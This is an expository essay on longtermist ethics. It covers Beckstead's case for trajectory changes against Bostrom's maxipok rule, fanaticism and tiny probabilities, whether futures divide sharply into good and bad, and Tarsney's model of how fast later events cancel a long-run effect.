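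The revised conclusion is at least as likely to be true as Bostrom's. If effects on existential risk determine what is best, then so do effects on the trajectory, because they include effects on existential risk. But it is also less informative. Someone trying to reduce existential risk can start by listing dangers, while someone trying to improve the trajectory has to work out what would improve it.

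Beckstead's reasoning also has a gap. He shows that one kind of trajectory change is more valuable than proximate benefits and faster development, so the best trajectory changes are too. This does not show that any of the smaller trajectory changes are also more valuable than those alternatives. Showing that would require doing the same calculation for one of them.

Suppose an international agreement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving all later societies slightly better political institutions, and that this would make the whole future a thousandth better. Its expected benefit is

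1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of the future's value. On Beckstead's figures, that is worth as much as 10,000 years of civilization, the same as cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million. The two are only approximately equal if extinction is a serious possibility for other reasons, because the agreement improves nothing if nobody survives to benefit. With a 90% chance of survival it is worth about a tenth less.

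The agreement will almost certainly have no lasting effect, and even if it does, each later generation will hardly notice the difference. Yet if we accept the case for the small cut in extinction risk, the same arithmetic makes the agreement one of the most valuable things anyone could do, a conclusion most of us would find strange. The comparison fails only if we have a reason to doubt one of the thousandths, and the most obvious thing to doubt is the assumption that an improvement in institutions would last as long as civilization does.

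### Why the bigger problem need not come first

Beckstead accepts that extinction would be a vastly bigger problem than slightly worse institutions, but considers this only weak evidence that we should work on extinction first. We also need to know how much an extra unit of effort would achieve, which depends on how difficult each problem is and how much work other people are already doing on it. Some part of the smaller problem may also be unusually easy to solve.

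Suppose, using invented numbers, that $100 million spent on preventing extinction would cut the risk by one in a million. The same money spent on reforming institutions would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of making the whole future a thousandth better. The reform is then worth 1/100,000 of the future, ten times as much as the cut in risk, even though extinction is a thousand times worse than missing out on the reform. If the reform had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of working, preventing extinction would be ten times better. So we can't work out which is the better use of the money just from knowing that extinction is the bigger problem.

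Beckstead says that small positive trajectory changes "may be significantly easier" to bring about, but he does not estimate how much easier. He finds existential risk reduction attractive partly because it helps even if we know almost nothing about the far future, whereas improving future institutions requires some idea of which ones will turn out well. Markets, governments and philanthropists also have little incentive to reduce existential risk, so cheap opportunities to do so may remain. His argument therefore removes a reason for always prioritizing existential risk, but does not give a reason to prioritize smaller trajectory changes instead.

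### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Both kinds of work are long shots, and Beckstead was troubled by how easily long shots can dominate a calculation of expected value. He presents the problem with a story called *The Devil at Your Deathbed*. You are dying, and God hands you a ticket for another year of happy life that works with probability 0.9999. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years with probability 0.9999², then for 100 years with probability 0.9999³, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and barely affects your chance of winning, so it seems foolish to refuse. But after about 100,000 exchanges you have a ticket for an unimaginably long life that works about one time in 20,000, and you will almost certainly die shortly. (Beckstead says that the odds are this bad after only 10,000 exchanges, but that is a slip, as the ticket would still work about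 37% of the time.)

There are only three ways out, and Beckstead finds all of them unattractive.

You can be *reckless* and accept every exchange, or *timid* and at some point refuse an enormous gain because of a tiny extra risk. Or you can deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. In a later paper in *Noûs*, Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

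If we maximize expected value, timidity requires an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Suppose 10 trillion years of happy life is already close to that limit. Beckstead describes two bets on a coin flip. The first gives 10 trillion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails, and the second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and two hours of misery for tails. A timid person has to choose the first, giving up a 50% chance of vastly more happy years to avoid a 50% chance of one more hour of misery. An upper limit also conflicts with Period Independence, since it means a century can be worth less merely because many other centuries went well.

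Period Independence sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, so together with Risk Neutrality it makes us reckless. Recklessness leads to *fanaticism*, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. Suppose you can have a million happy years for certain. If you are reckless, you would prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer finite life. The same chance of living forever is better still, so by transitivity it is also better than a million years for certain. This reasoning works for any finite life and any probability above zero.

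Beckstead points out that anyone who tried to avoid this problem by really giving infinite outcomes a probability of exactly zero should be willing to bet their life savings against a penny that no such outcome is possible. Hardly anyone would take that bet.

Beckstead thinks that fanaticism might not make much practical difference for now. If infinite value is achievable at all, our descendants will be far better placed to discover how, so the best thing we can do may be to help them survive and flourish. Similarly, someone in 1500 who wanted people to have telephones would have done better to support education than to try to design them. But this only postpones the problem. Our descendants might become almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and a fanatic would still have them spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a very good finite society.

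The paradox also affects the choice between reducing existential risk and making smaller trajectory changes, which Beckstead discusses in his seventh chapter. If all infinitely good outcomes are equally good, a fanatic cares only about the probability of reaching one. Preventing an existential catastrophe might make the difference between a finite and an infinite amount of value, but a smaller trajectory change by definition cannot, so reducing existential risk again takes priority. Smaller changes may still be important if some infinite outcomes are better than others and the value of what we do does not depend on what is happening in remote regions of space.

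If we are timid, the results depend on how high the limit is and what we count towards it. If the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many flourishing civilizations, and they all count, the value of the world may already be at its limit, in which case almost nothing we do can make it better. If the limit is very high and applies only to our own civilization, most of the third chapter's arithmetic would still hold.

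Beckstead's assumptions imply fanaticism, which he considers very implausible, and he concedes that this should make us more skeptical of the assumptions. Having no solution, he recommends that we keep using principles we know to be inconsistent, applying each where it gives plausible results, because nobody has found a consistent set that does better. This means ranking options non-transitively, and he claims only that this is the best we can do for now, not that it is ultimately correct.

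The concession weakens the third chapter's argument but doesn't refute it. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk is small, but it is far larger than the chances in the fanatic's gambles, and people often take precautions against chances of that size. We wear seat belts even though the chance of dying on any single car journey is lower. But we make thousands of car journeys, so the chances add up over a lifetime. Humanity has only one future, so our luck can't average out in the same way. It is a matter of judgement how far to trust expected value in a single gamble like this, and Beckstead admits that he can't give an exact rule.

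### Later restatements

By his August 2013 lecture, Beckstead was presenting the argument more cautiously. In the abstract, which GCRI published in full, he called the priority of long-term effects a "rough generalization" about policies and projects that could have a large positive impact. He defended more tentatively the further claim that this priority should significantly change how we evaluate such policies and projects. One of the possible objections he listed was that the argument resembles Pascal's Wager, which holds that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it prudent to believe in God.

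The 2014 restatement does not rely on Additionality. Beckstead wrote it for people who think the case for the long-run future rests on obscure and disputable claims about the value of creating extra people. Preventing extinction is important mainly because it allows more people to exist, but we can also change how good future people's lives are.

Beckstead starts from an example of Parfit's. A community can conserve certain resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people will live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually entirely different people will exist. Those who live in the depleted world can't complain that conservation would have made them better off, because they would never have existed if the community had conserved. Yet almost everyone agrees that the loss of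 quality of life is a reason to conserve. People with person-affecting views generally accept that they need to explain this reason rather than deny it.

Beckstead adds the *Principle of Scale*: other things being equal, improving the quality of life of whoever occupies *N* positions in the future is *N* times better than doing so for one. He counts positions because different people would occupy them depending on what we do. If depletion would affect a hundred times as many people, conservation is a hundred times as important. If the expected number of future people is astronomical and there is some way to make their lives better, long-run quality of life is more important than any short-run benefit.

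This version supports smaller trajectory changes better than preventing extinction. Beckstead notes that someone who accepts it might give no weight to extinction. For a person who does not think that creating happy people is good, improving the lives of whoever will exist may be far more valuable than ensuring that anyone exists. That would reverse Bostrom's order of priority. Other existential catastrophes would still matter, since some leave a large population living badly.

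The Principle of Scale does not remove the other difficulties. Beckstead calls the assumptions about numbers and influence "the most questionable steps". Some philosophers also reject the principle itself, because they think helping one more person matters less when many people already exist. Beckstead supports it with an intuition of Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, who said he would pay a dollar for a 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* is. But Karnofsky specified that the probability must be robust, and said he would not pay a stranger in the street who promised the same thing. Beckstead's 1% figures are reasonable betting odds, chosen because nobody knows the real chances, so it isn't clear that Karnofsky's intuition extends to them. Beckstead leaves the question of robust probabilities out of the restatement, although he considers it more important than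 the moral philosophy he discusses.

The argument reappeared in 2019 as *A Brief Argument for the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a chapter in a collection on effective altruism edited by Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer. The main thesis did not change, and *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, quotes the same sentence from both the dissertation and the chapter. The emphasis, however, moved towards practical options. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Beckstead argues that the best available interventions get most of their expected value from their effects on the long-run future. These interventions include reducing the risk of premature extinction and making "other significantly beneficial" trajectory changes more likely, and the abstract does not rank one above the other.

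By then the argument was part of a larger literature on longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that the view holds under a much wider range of empirical, moral and decision-theoretic assumptions than earlier authors had used. They also distinguish the claim that far-future effects matter most to how good our options are from the claim that we ought to act accordingly. Beckstead had considered only the goodness of consequences.

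Greaves and Tarsney hold that the standard argument for longtermism supports only a rather minimal form of it. Even if improving the long-run future is the best use of the next million dollars, there may be too few good opportunities of that kind to absorb the next trillion.

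## Whether futures divide sharply into good and bad

In his e-mail to Beckstead, Bostrom did not deny that the revised principle is more likely to be true than maxipok, but he thought this was a poor reason to prefer it. Anyone can make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it. Weakened far enough, it becomes "do what is best", which is certainly correct but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Bostrom called this "perfect sterility". He wrote that to get a useful principle, we have to look at the world and not just at our concepts.

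Bostrom argued that Maxipok already covers many trajectory changes, because a civilization that becomes permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state has suffered an existential catastrophe. He also said the concept of existential risk is useful to the extent that likely futures are either very good or very bad. If many equally plausible futures range gradually from bad to good, we need a more complicated calculation. One reason he gave to expect a sharp division is that extinction is close to all-or-nothing. Another is that many civilizations that are good enough may approach the best possible course over time, wherever they start.

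Bostrom also conceded that a fuller analysis would have to go beyond this. Some futures may be worse than extinction, and reducing their probability is important. Humanity's values and its ability to coordinate might also vary in degree, and how good the long-term outcome is might vary with them. He suggested aiming for a civilization that we could trust to settle moral questions well where they have answers, and to find widely acceptable compromises where they don't.

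Beckstead agreed that much depends on whether surviving civilizations converge on something close to the best outcome. But he thought we would need to be highly confident that they do before the size of the future alone could show that reducing existential risk comes first. He also denied that Bostrom's definition covers every permanent flaw. When a commenter argued that an unbreakable tyrannical constitution would itself be an existential catastrophe, Beckstead replied that only "drastic" losses count. He tentatively suggested that an early space-faring society might cause a smaller loss by distributing resources according to wealth, so that people who would use them well get less. Or its constitution might favour some classes of people and require a large majority to amend, which reformers never win. In both cases the future would be permanently some fraction worse than it could have been.

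### When maxipok ranks actions correctly

Suppose we score every possible future from 0, which is no better than extinction, to 1, which is as good as things can realistically get. If every future scores exactly 0 or 1, and the OK futures are those that score 1, then the expected value of an action is

1 × P(OK) + 0 × P(not OK) = P(OK).

Ranking actions by expected value is then the same as ranking them by the probability of an OK outcome, so maxipok always gives the right answer. It still works if every future's value is close to 0 or 1, as long as the differences within each group are too small to affect the ranking.

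Now add a third kind of future, a mediocre one that scores 0.4, and compare two actions.

| | Extinction (0) | Mediocre (0.4) | Excellent (1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.56 |
| Build shelters | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Reform institutions | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.62 |

If mediocre futures count as OK, the shelters raise the probability of an OK outcome to 90% and the reform leaves it at 80%. Under maxipok, the shelters are therefore the better choice, although the reform has the higher expected value.

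A defender of maxipok could reply that losing 60% of the possible value is drastic, so a mediocre future is an existential catastrophe. Only excellent futures then count as OK, and maxipok correctly recommends the reform. But the rule makes some mistakes wherever we draw the line. With this one, it wrongly ranks the shelters no higher than doing nothing. It would also still recommend the reform if better shelters removed the whole 20% risk of extinction, even though those shelters would be the best option, with an expected value of 0.64.

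A spread of values causes this problem only if we can influence which of the surviving futures we get. If we couldn't change how good the future is on average given survival, maxipok would rank actions correctly even if some surviving futures were ten times better than others.

### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found Beckstead's post too abstract. He wrote that maxipok comes partly from practical features of the actual risks, which are full of thresholds. One is extinction, as in Parfit's comparison of the two wars. He saw advanced AI as a pass-fail test, in which humanity has to build a self-improving system with stable and suitable goals before something permanently prevents it. If we pass, the system can work out the details of a good future, so small differences in how well we do hardly matter.

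Beckstead accepted that some scenarios have thresholds like these. But he thought decentralized futures, in which markets or democracies continue to shape what happens, were also plausible, and that gradual differences could matter much more in them. The thresholds therefore support maxipok only to the extent that we expect the kind of future Yudkowsky expected.

Yudkowsky also argued that if even one project to reduce existential risk is better than the broad alternatives, we can compare projects by their effect on existential risk alone. Other participants pointed out that a project may run out of useful ways to spend money, and that its side effects on the rest of the trajectory also count. Suppose two projects reduce the risk of extinction equally, but one leaves a single government in control of everything. We would want to know what that government is like before calling the projects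 equally good.

### A definition in terms of expected value

In a 2015 paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Bostrom's definition requires the loss of potential to be permanent, which can make it hard to apply. Suppose a worthless totalitarian regime takes over the world and has a 95% chance of lasting forever. On Bostrom's definition, we can't yet say whether an existential catastrophe has happened, because humanity may escape. On the new definition, one has already happened, since about 95% of the expected value is gone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also named an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe".

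Their definition is easier to use while events are still unfolding, but it does not make maxipok equivalent to maximizing expected value. "A large fraction" is about as vague as "drastic", and small losses add up. If a hundred events each destroy 1% of the remaining expected value, only about 37% is left, although none of them was an existential catastrophe. The definition also allows the future to turn out very well after an existential catastrophe, as it may if humanity escapes from the regime.

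### The later case against a sharp division

MacAskill and Assadi returned to the dispute in January 2026, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. They use the name *Dichotomy* for the assumption behind maxipok, which is that possible futures cluster tightly around two values, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing we do can move the future anywhere else. To illustrate how maxipok can go wrong if Dichotomy is false, they describe a case in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilization 5% less valuable at all later times.

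To analyse such cases, MacAskill and Assadi divide the impact of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Write *b* for a baseline in which we do nothing useful and *x* for the action. The action's impact is then

(*Pₓ* − *P_b*)*K_b* + *Pₓ*(*Kₓ* − *K_b*).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe occurs. If we set *K_b* to 1 and ignore other risks, the world government gains 0.01 on the first term and loses 0.05 on the second. Choosing it would follow maxipok but make the future 0.04 worse overall. It would have to remove a 5% risk of extinction to break even. The case is invented, so it shows that following maxipok can do harm, but not how often.

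MacAskill and Assadi consider three possible reasons to believe Dichotomy. A near-best future might be so easy to achieve that almost any surviving civilization would reach one. The best way of using resources might be so much better than the others that every future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. Or, as Bostrom suggested, surviving civilizations might converge on the best future even if it is hard to find.

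### How small the target is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of the possible value a future would contain if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to find out what is best and bring it about. They measure this against a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly great one has at least 50%. They define these percentages using gambles. The best feasible future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin flip between the best feasible future and early extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

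Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a "common-sense utopia" could lack most of the possible value, even if everyone living in it approved of it. In this future, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives in a variety of cultures, war is over, nature has recovered and there is very little suffering. Many people would think this about as good as the future could be.

One reason is size, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If twice as many good lives are twice as good, an ideal society that settled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible. Another reason is the treatment of digital minds. A society might own them as it owns software, which could be a terrible wrong. It might instead give them the vote, and they might soon outnumber humans. On views that give special importance to human values, that would lose almost everything.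 People could also be mistaken about what makes a life go well. They might create beings who feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, or beings with rich and varied lives but much less happiness than they could have had. We can't avoid these errors just by being cautious, because for many of these choices every option looks disastrous on some reasonable moral view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to show how a few mistakes could lose so much of the future's value. They treat that value as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the top 0.1% of futures score about 0.48 or more. A future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, or 7% of 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half of 0.48, which is the threshold for being mostly great. The result depends heavily on the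 number of factors. With two, about 17% of futures would be mostly great.

The model makes great futures rare, but it doesn't support Dichotomy. Its futures cluster near zero and become gradually rarer as their value increases, with no second cluster. With five factors, more than half of the expected value comes from futures worth between a tenth and a half of the best feasible one. If the real future is anything like the model, we can't ignore the futures in the middle of the range.

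Many more futures would count as near-best if there were an upper limit on how good a future can be and a common-sense utopia came close to it. This fits many people's intuitions, since hardly anyone would give up such a utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill's own view implies that a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is preferable to many futures that seem wonderful, which they admit is hard to accept.

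But an upper limit helps only in a specific form. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of aliens, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. A very short stretch of a curve is almost straight, so in practice our contribution would count almost as if there were no limit. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, we still have to decide whether goods and bads share one limit or have separate ones. With separate limits, a large civilization could reach the limit on goods and still lose much of its value by containing a very small proportion of bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that near-best futures are easy to reach only on a narrow range of views, in which the limit applies to humanity's contribution and to goods and bads taken together.

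It is also hard to believe that there is a limit on how bad the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi point out that ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. If a common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit of value, and civilization could fill roughly 10²² star systems with suffering, then humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if the worst outcome had more than about a one in 10²² chance. That would be a reason to promote extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, replied that vast numbers of miserable lives are unlikely as long as people can choose to end their lives, except where someone creates suffering as a threat. This is a fair point about free adults, but farm animals have no such choice, and digital minds might not have one either.

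The remaining argument for Dichotomy from the size of the target is that the target is tiny and everything outside it is nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi state this roughly as the claim that the best likely uses of resources produce over a thousand times as much value as the average of the other worthwhile uses. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceptions such as brightness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that the extremes may be less extreme. We can't infer much from this evidence about minds that people might design in the distant future, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Their agnosticism is consistent with *No Easy Eutopia*, which requires only that most uses of resources fall well short of the best one. A use that is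 30% as good as the best would fall well short of it but would still be far too valuable for Dichotomy.

### Whether survivors would aim for it

Even if few possible futures are good, reaching one need not be hard if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it, assuming nothing else stood in their way.

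People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but this tells us little about whether they would agree on what the best future is, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, can agree with someone who wants people to get what they want that we should cure malaria. If the two could design whole new kinds of life, they would design very different ones. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

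Past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, is also weak evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that we judge it by modern values, so we would expect history to have moved towards them. Much of this progress also happened because the victims could protest, strike and persuade. Chickens can't do any of this, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Future engineers might create digital minds that never complain, however their owners treat them.

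Advanced AI may not solve the problem, though some people expect it to by making everyone better informed and vastly richer. Better information would settle many factual disagreements, but AI advisers can only help people who want to know what is right and are willing to act on it. Many people would ignore advice that conflicted with what they already cared about. Greater wealth should leave more for altruism once people have met their own needs. But by Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield around $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. People could also spend unlimited wealth on monuments to themselves or on a mistaken ideology.

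The two authors' main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be very strange to us, and people who discover them may not care, or may avoid learning them for fear of being changed. If there are no such truths, what is right depends on what each person would value after reflection, and there is little reason to expect people who start with different values and reflect in different ways to end up with exactly the same ones. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently.

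A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that moral views should converge among decision-makers who want to do whatever is right. Each of them is uncertain about morality, so sharing evidence should bring their views closer together, as certain mathematical results about rational agreement suggest. But those results normally assume that people share the same prior probabilities, which is doubtful for moral views. As the commenter noted, the argument also doesn't apply to people who are committed to particular causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information won't give them the same goal.

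MacAskill previously thought that the future, given survival, would achieve less than 1% of its possible value in expectation. After working through the arguments for convergence and trade, he raised his estimate to 5–10%. This is a personal judgement, but it is far from the near-certainty of a near-best future that Bostrom's suggestion would require to justify maxipok by itself.

### Trade between people with different values

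Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if we reach a mostly great future, the most likely route is for a minority to aim at it and bargain with everyone else. Groups that care about different things can often both gain from a trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group of total utilitarians want as many flourishing lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach. The majority would get nearly everything it wants, and the utilitarians would lose only one galaxy in 20 billion.

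The bargain works so well because the majority is satisfied with one galaxy. If two groups both wanted as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, any galaxy one gained would be a loss to the other. An equal split would give each about half of what it wanted, and trade could do little to improve on that. Bargaining also allows threats. A group that knows what another hates most could threaten to produce it unless the other makes concessions, and carrying out such threats could make the future much worse. How much trade helps therefore depends on what the groups want and whether they can prevent extortion.

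MacAskill and Assadi also base one of their two general arguments against Dichotomy on division. If several groups with different values share the universe, its total value depends on how much each of them controls. Even if only one group uses its resources well and the rest produce nothing of value, the future could be worth 10%, 40% or 80% of the maximum. A slightly larger share for that group would improve the future slightly.

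The same commenter who defended convergence thought division might instead favour maxipok. If there were thousands of independent territories, good and bad ones would average out and most surviving futures would have about the same value. Suppose each of 10,000 territories has a 30% chance of turning out well. The proportion that do will almost certainly be between 29% and 31%. But a change that raised every territory's chance from 30% to 33% would make the whole future about a tenth better. Averaging removes the effects of luck within each territory but not of anything that influences all of them, such as the first settlers' values.

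MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is from uncertainty about whether civilizations converge, whether value has a limit and how much better the best uses of resources are. If we give some weight to theories on which futures divide sharply and some to theories on which they don't, we should assign substantial probability to futures of intermediate value. This argument could fail if far more were at stake on the theories with a sharp division, because those theories would then dominate the calculation. MacAskill and Assadi object that comparing stakes across moral theories in this way gives even more weight to less plausible theories with still higher stakes, which is another form of the fanaticism that troubled Beckstead.

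### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom treated maxipok as a rule of thumb with exceptions. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at a conference in Oxford, compared it to how a chess program evaluates positions. The program can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so it looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions using rough signs of strength, such as how many pieces each side has. "Maximize expected value" would be the right instruction for an altruist, but it is no easier to apply to a particular decision than "win the game" is for the program. Bostrom named two kinds of exception: it might be worth accepting a slightly higher existential risk to avoid a future much worse than extinction, and some trajectory changes are less than drastic.

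A commenter on *Against Maxipok* made a similar objection, arguing that a rule of thumb is neither true nor false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with alternative rules. MacAskill and Assadi test a much stricter version of maxipok, which says that in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. A single counterexample refutes that version but not a rule of thumb. The commenter wanted any replacement for maxipok to give practical guidance for finding better actions. The paper suggests some actions, such as putting expiry dates on major treaties so that governments have to renew them, but the commenter thought it hadn't shown that pursuing these would do more good than following maxipok.

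This commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most lasting arrangements that predictably move us away from the best futures may leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, so anyone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. *No Easy Eutopia* makes this idea more plausible than it first seems. If a few mistakes can lose nearly all the value, then many of the trajectory changes Forethought cares about are existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition, and part of the dispute is about what to call them.

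But the weaker claim fits some of the examples much better than others. Civilization could easily lose more than 90% of its value under a dictator who keeps power for ever. It would lose much less under a constitution that slightly favours the wrong people, or if the best-motivated group got 30% of the galaxies instead of 40%, and maxipok would not count those losses. Applying maxipok in its broad sense would also mean working out which permanent regimes are drastically bad. That requires many of the same moral judgements as Beckstead's principle, so maxipok loses much of the simplicity that was its main advantage.

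Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* defended maxipok on political grounds. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do anything that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. That is a good reason for governments to cooperate against extinction first, since all of them would consider it a disaster. It gives much less support to maxipok as a whole, because governments would also have to agree on which futures are catastrophes even though humanity survives, and some might want a future that others consider catastrophic.

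## Whether a change made now can last

Even if surviving civilizations don't converge on the best outcome, maxipok would still rank actions correctly if every improvement other than preventing a catastrophe eventually faded. A commenter on Beckstead's 2013 post argued that we should expect this. Nobody can undo extinction, but our descendants will know far more than we do and can change anything else they dislike. Whatever we do to the English language, the American political system or the New York subway will almost certainly be irrelevant in five thousand years, just as the politics of Old Kingdom Egypt is irrelevant today.

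The commenter challenged Beckstead to name a lasting flaw that meets four conditions. Future people could never remove it, even if removing it were a good idea. It would be a significant loss, even compared with extinction, but would not itself be an existential catastrophe. And we could predictably influence it at least as well as we can influence extinction risk.

Beckstead's first answer was weak. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who thought it conceivable that English, base-ten arithmetic or the Windows operating system might last for trillions of years. The commenter called this preposterous, and asked which of the theologian Peter Abelard's effects on modern values anyone could have predicted in the twelfth century. Beckstead replied that he had claimed only that many activities could have *unpredictable* lasting effects. This reply is consistent with his post but doesn't meet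 the fourth condition.

He later apologized for being defensive and offered three candidates. Two are the unequal division of resources and the biased constitution from his dispute with Bostrom. The third is an inferior technical standard that everyone uses because switching would cost too much. Customary units in the United States may be an example.

The third candidate is much weaker than the other two. Beckstead thought such a standard could reduce the future's value by only an extremely small fraction, and the length of the future is a reason to agree. Suppose switching would cost a year's output, and the better standard would raise output by a millionth. The switch would make up for that loss in a million years, so a civilization that expected to last a billion should make it. A standard that isn't worth replacing over such a period must do almost no harm. The resource and constitution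 cases avoid this problem because the people who could fix the flaw benefit from it.

Beckstead also conceded that people worry more about extinction because later generations will probably notice and repair most other flaws, provided they have the right values. He agreed that the specific details of most standards will very plausibly disappear in the long run. He had no quantitative argument for the importance of smaller trajectory changes and saw no clear way to develop one.

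### States that tend to last

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill call the general form of this worry the washing-out hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the expected difference between our options shrinks over time, fast enough that near-term effects usually matter most. It is about expected effects, since actual effects may never fade. Curing a child's blindness changes whom he meets and when, and eventually changes who is born, for as long as there are people. But we have no idea whether those later changes will be good or bad, so they make little or no difference to the expected value of the cure.

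Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions wash out, and describe the circumstances in which they would not. Each possible condition of the world at a single moment can be treated as a point, and history as a path through these points. A persistent state is a set of points that the path tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters. Suppose there are two such states, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither yet but may soon settle into one. If we can make the better one more likely now, the expected benefit will last, because the world would tend to stay in whichever state it entered.

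Their clearest example is the choice between extinction and survival. If humanity dies out, it almost certainly won't evolve again, and if it survives this century, it may go on for a very long time. They also mention the values the world eventually settles on, a totalitarian world government, and a future controlled by an artificial intelligence that never dies or changes its goals. Persistent states last by definition, but we can't use the definition to determine whether any particular constitution or moral code is one.

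A benefit can also last without a persistent state. In a footnote to his paper on the problem, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines that the quality of a society's moral values drifts at random, with equal chances of rising or falling one step in each period. If we move the society one step up today, its expected position is one step higher at every later time, although it won't stay at any particular level. But if something such as human nature or competition between states tends to pull the society back towards a normal level, the extra step gradually disappears.

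### How fast later events cancel an effect

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calculates how much less a change is worth if it may not last. He considers someone who tries to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. Two kinds of event can cancel the effect. A negative event puts the world into the worse state even though the effort succeeded, as when a coup overthrows a good constitution. A positive event puts the world into the better state even though the effort failed, as when a later generation adopts the same constitution. So the worse state has to be persistent too. Otherwise the effort only brings forward an improvement that would have happened anyway.

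Let *r* be the rate at which cancelling events of both kinds occur, per year. If *r* is constant, the probability that our effect is still there after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). A change that makes each year better by an amount *b* then has an expected value of

*b* × ∫ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = *b*/*r*,

where the integral runs over all future time. The effect lasts for 1/*r* years on average. If *r* is 0.001, that is 1,000 years, even if civilization itself goes on for 10 billion.

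Beckstead's arithmetic depends heavily on how long a change lasts. He counted a change as important if it made the whole future a millionth better, which on his figures is worth 10,000 years of civilization. If the improvement lasts only 1,000 years on average, it is worth a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. That might still be worthwhile, but we could no longer say it matters more than anything else just because the future is long.

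Tarsney applies the model to preventing extinction because the numbers are easier to estimate. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. For work on existential risk, he makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if humanity devoted all its labour for the next thousand years to surviving that long, it would raise the chance of success by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that life on Earth will stay about as valuable as it is now.

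In one version of the model, humanity stays on Earth for at most another 500 million years. In the other, it starts settling the stars a thousand years from now and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. The table gives the safety grant's value as a multiple of the health grant's.

| Cancelling events per year | Average time until the first | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
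|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

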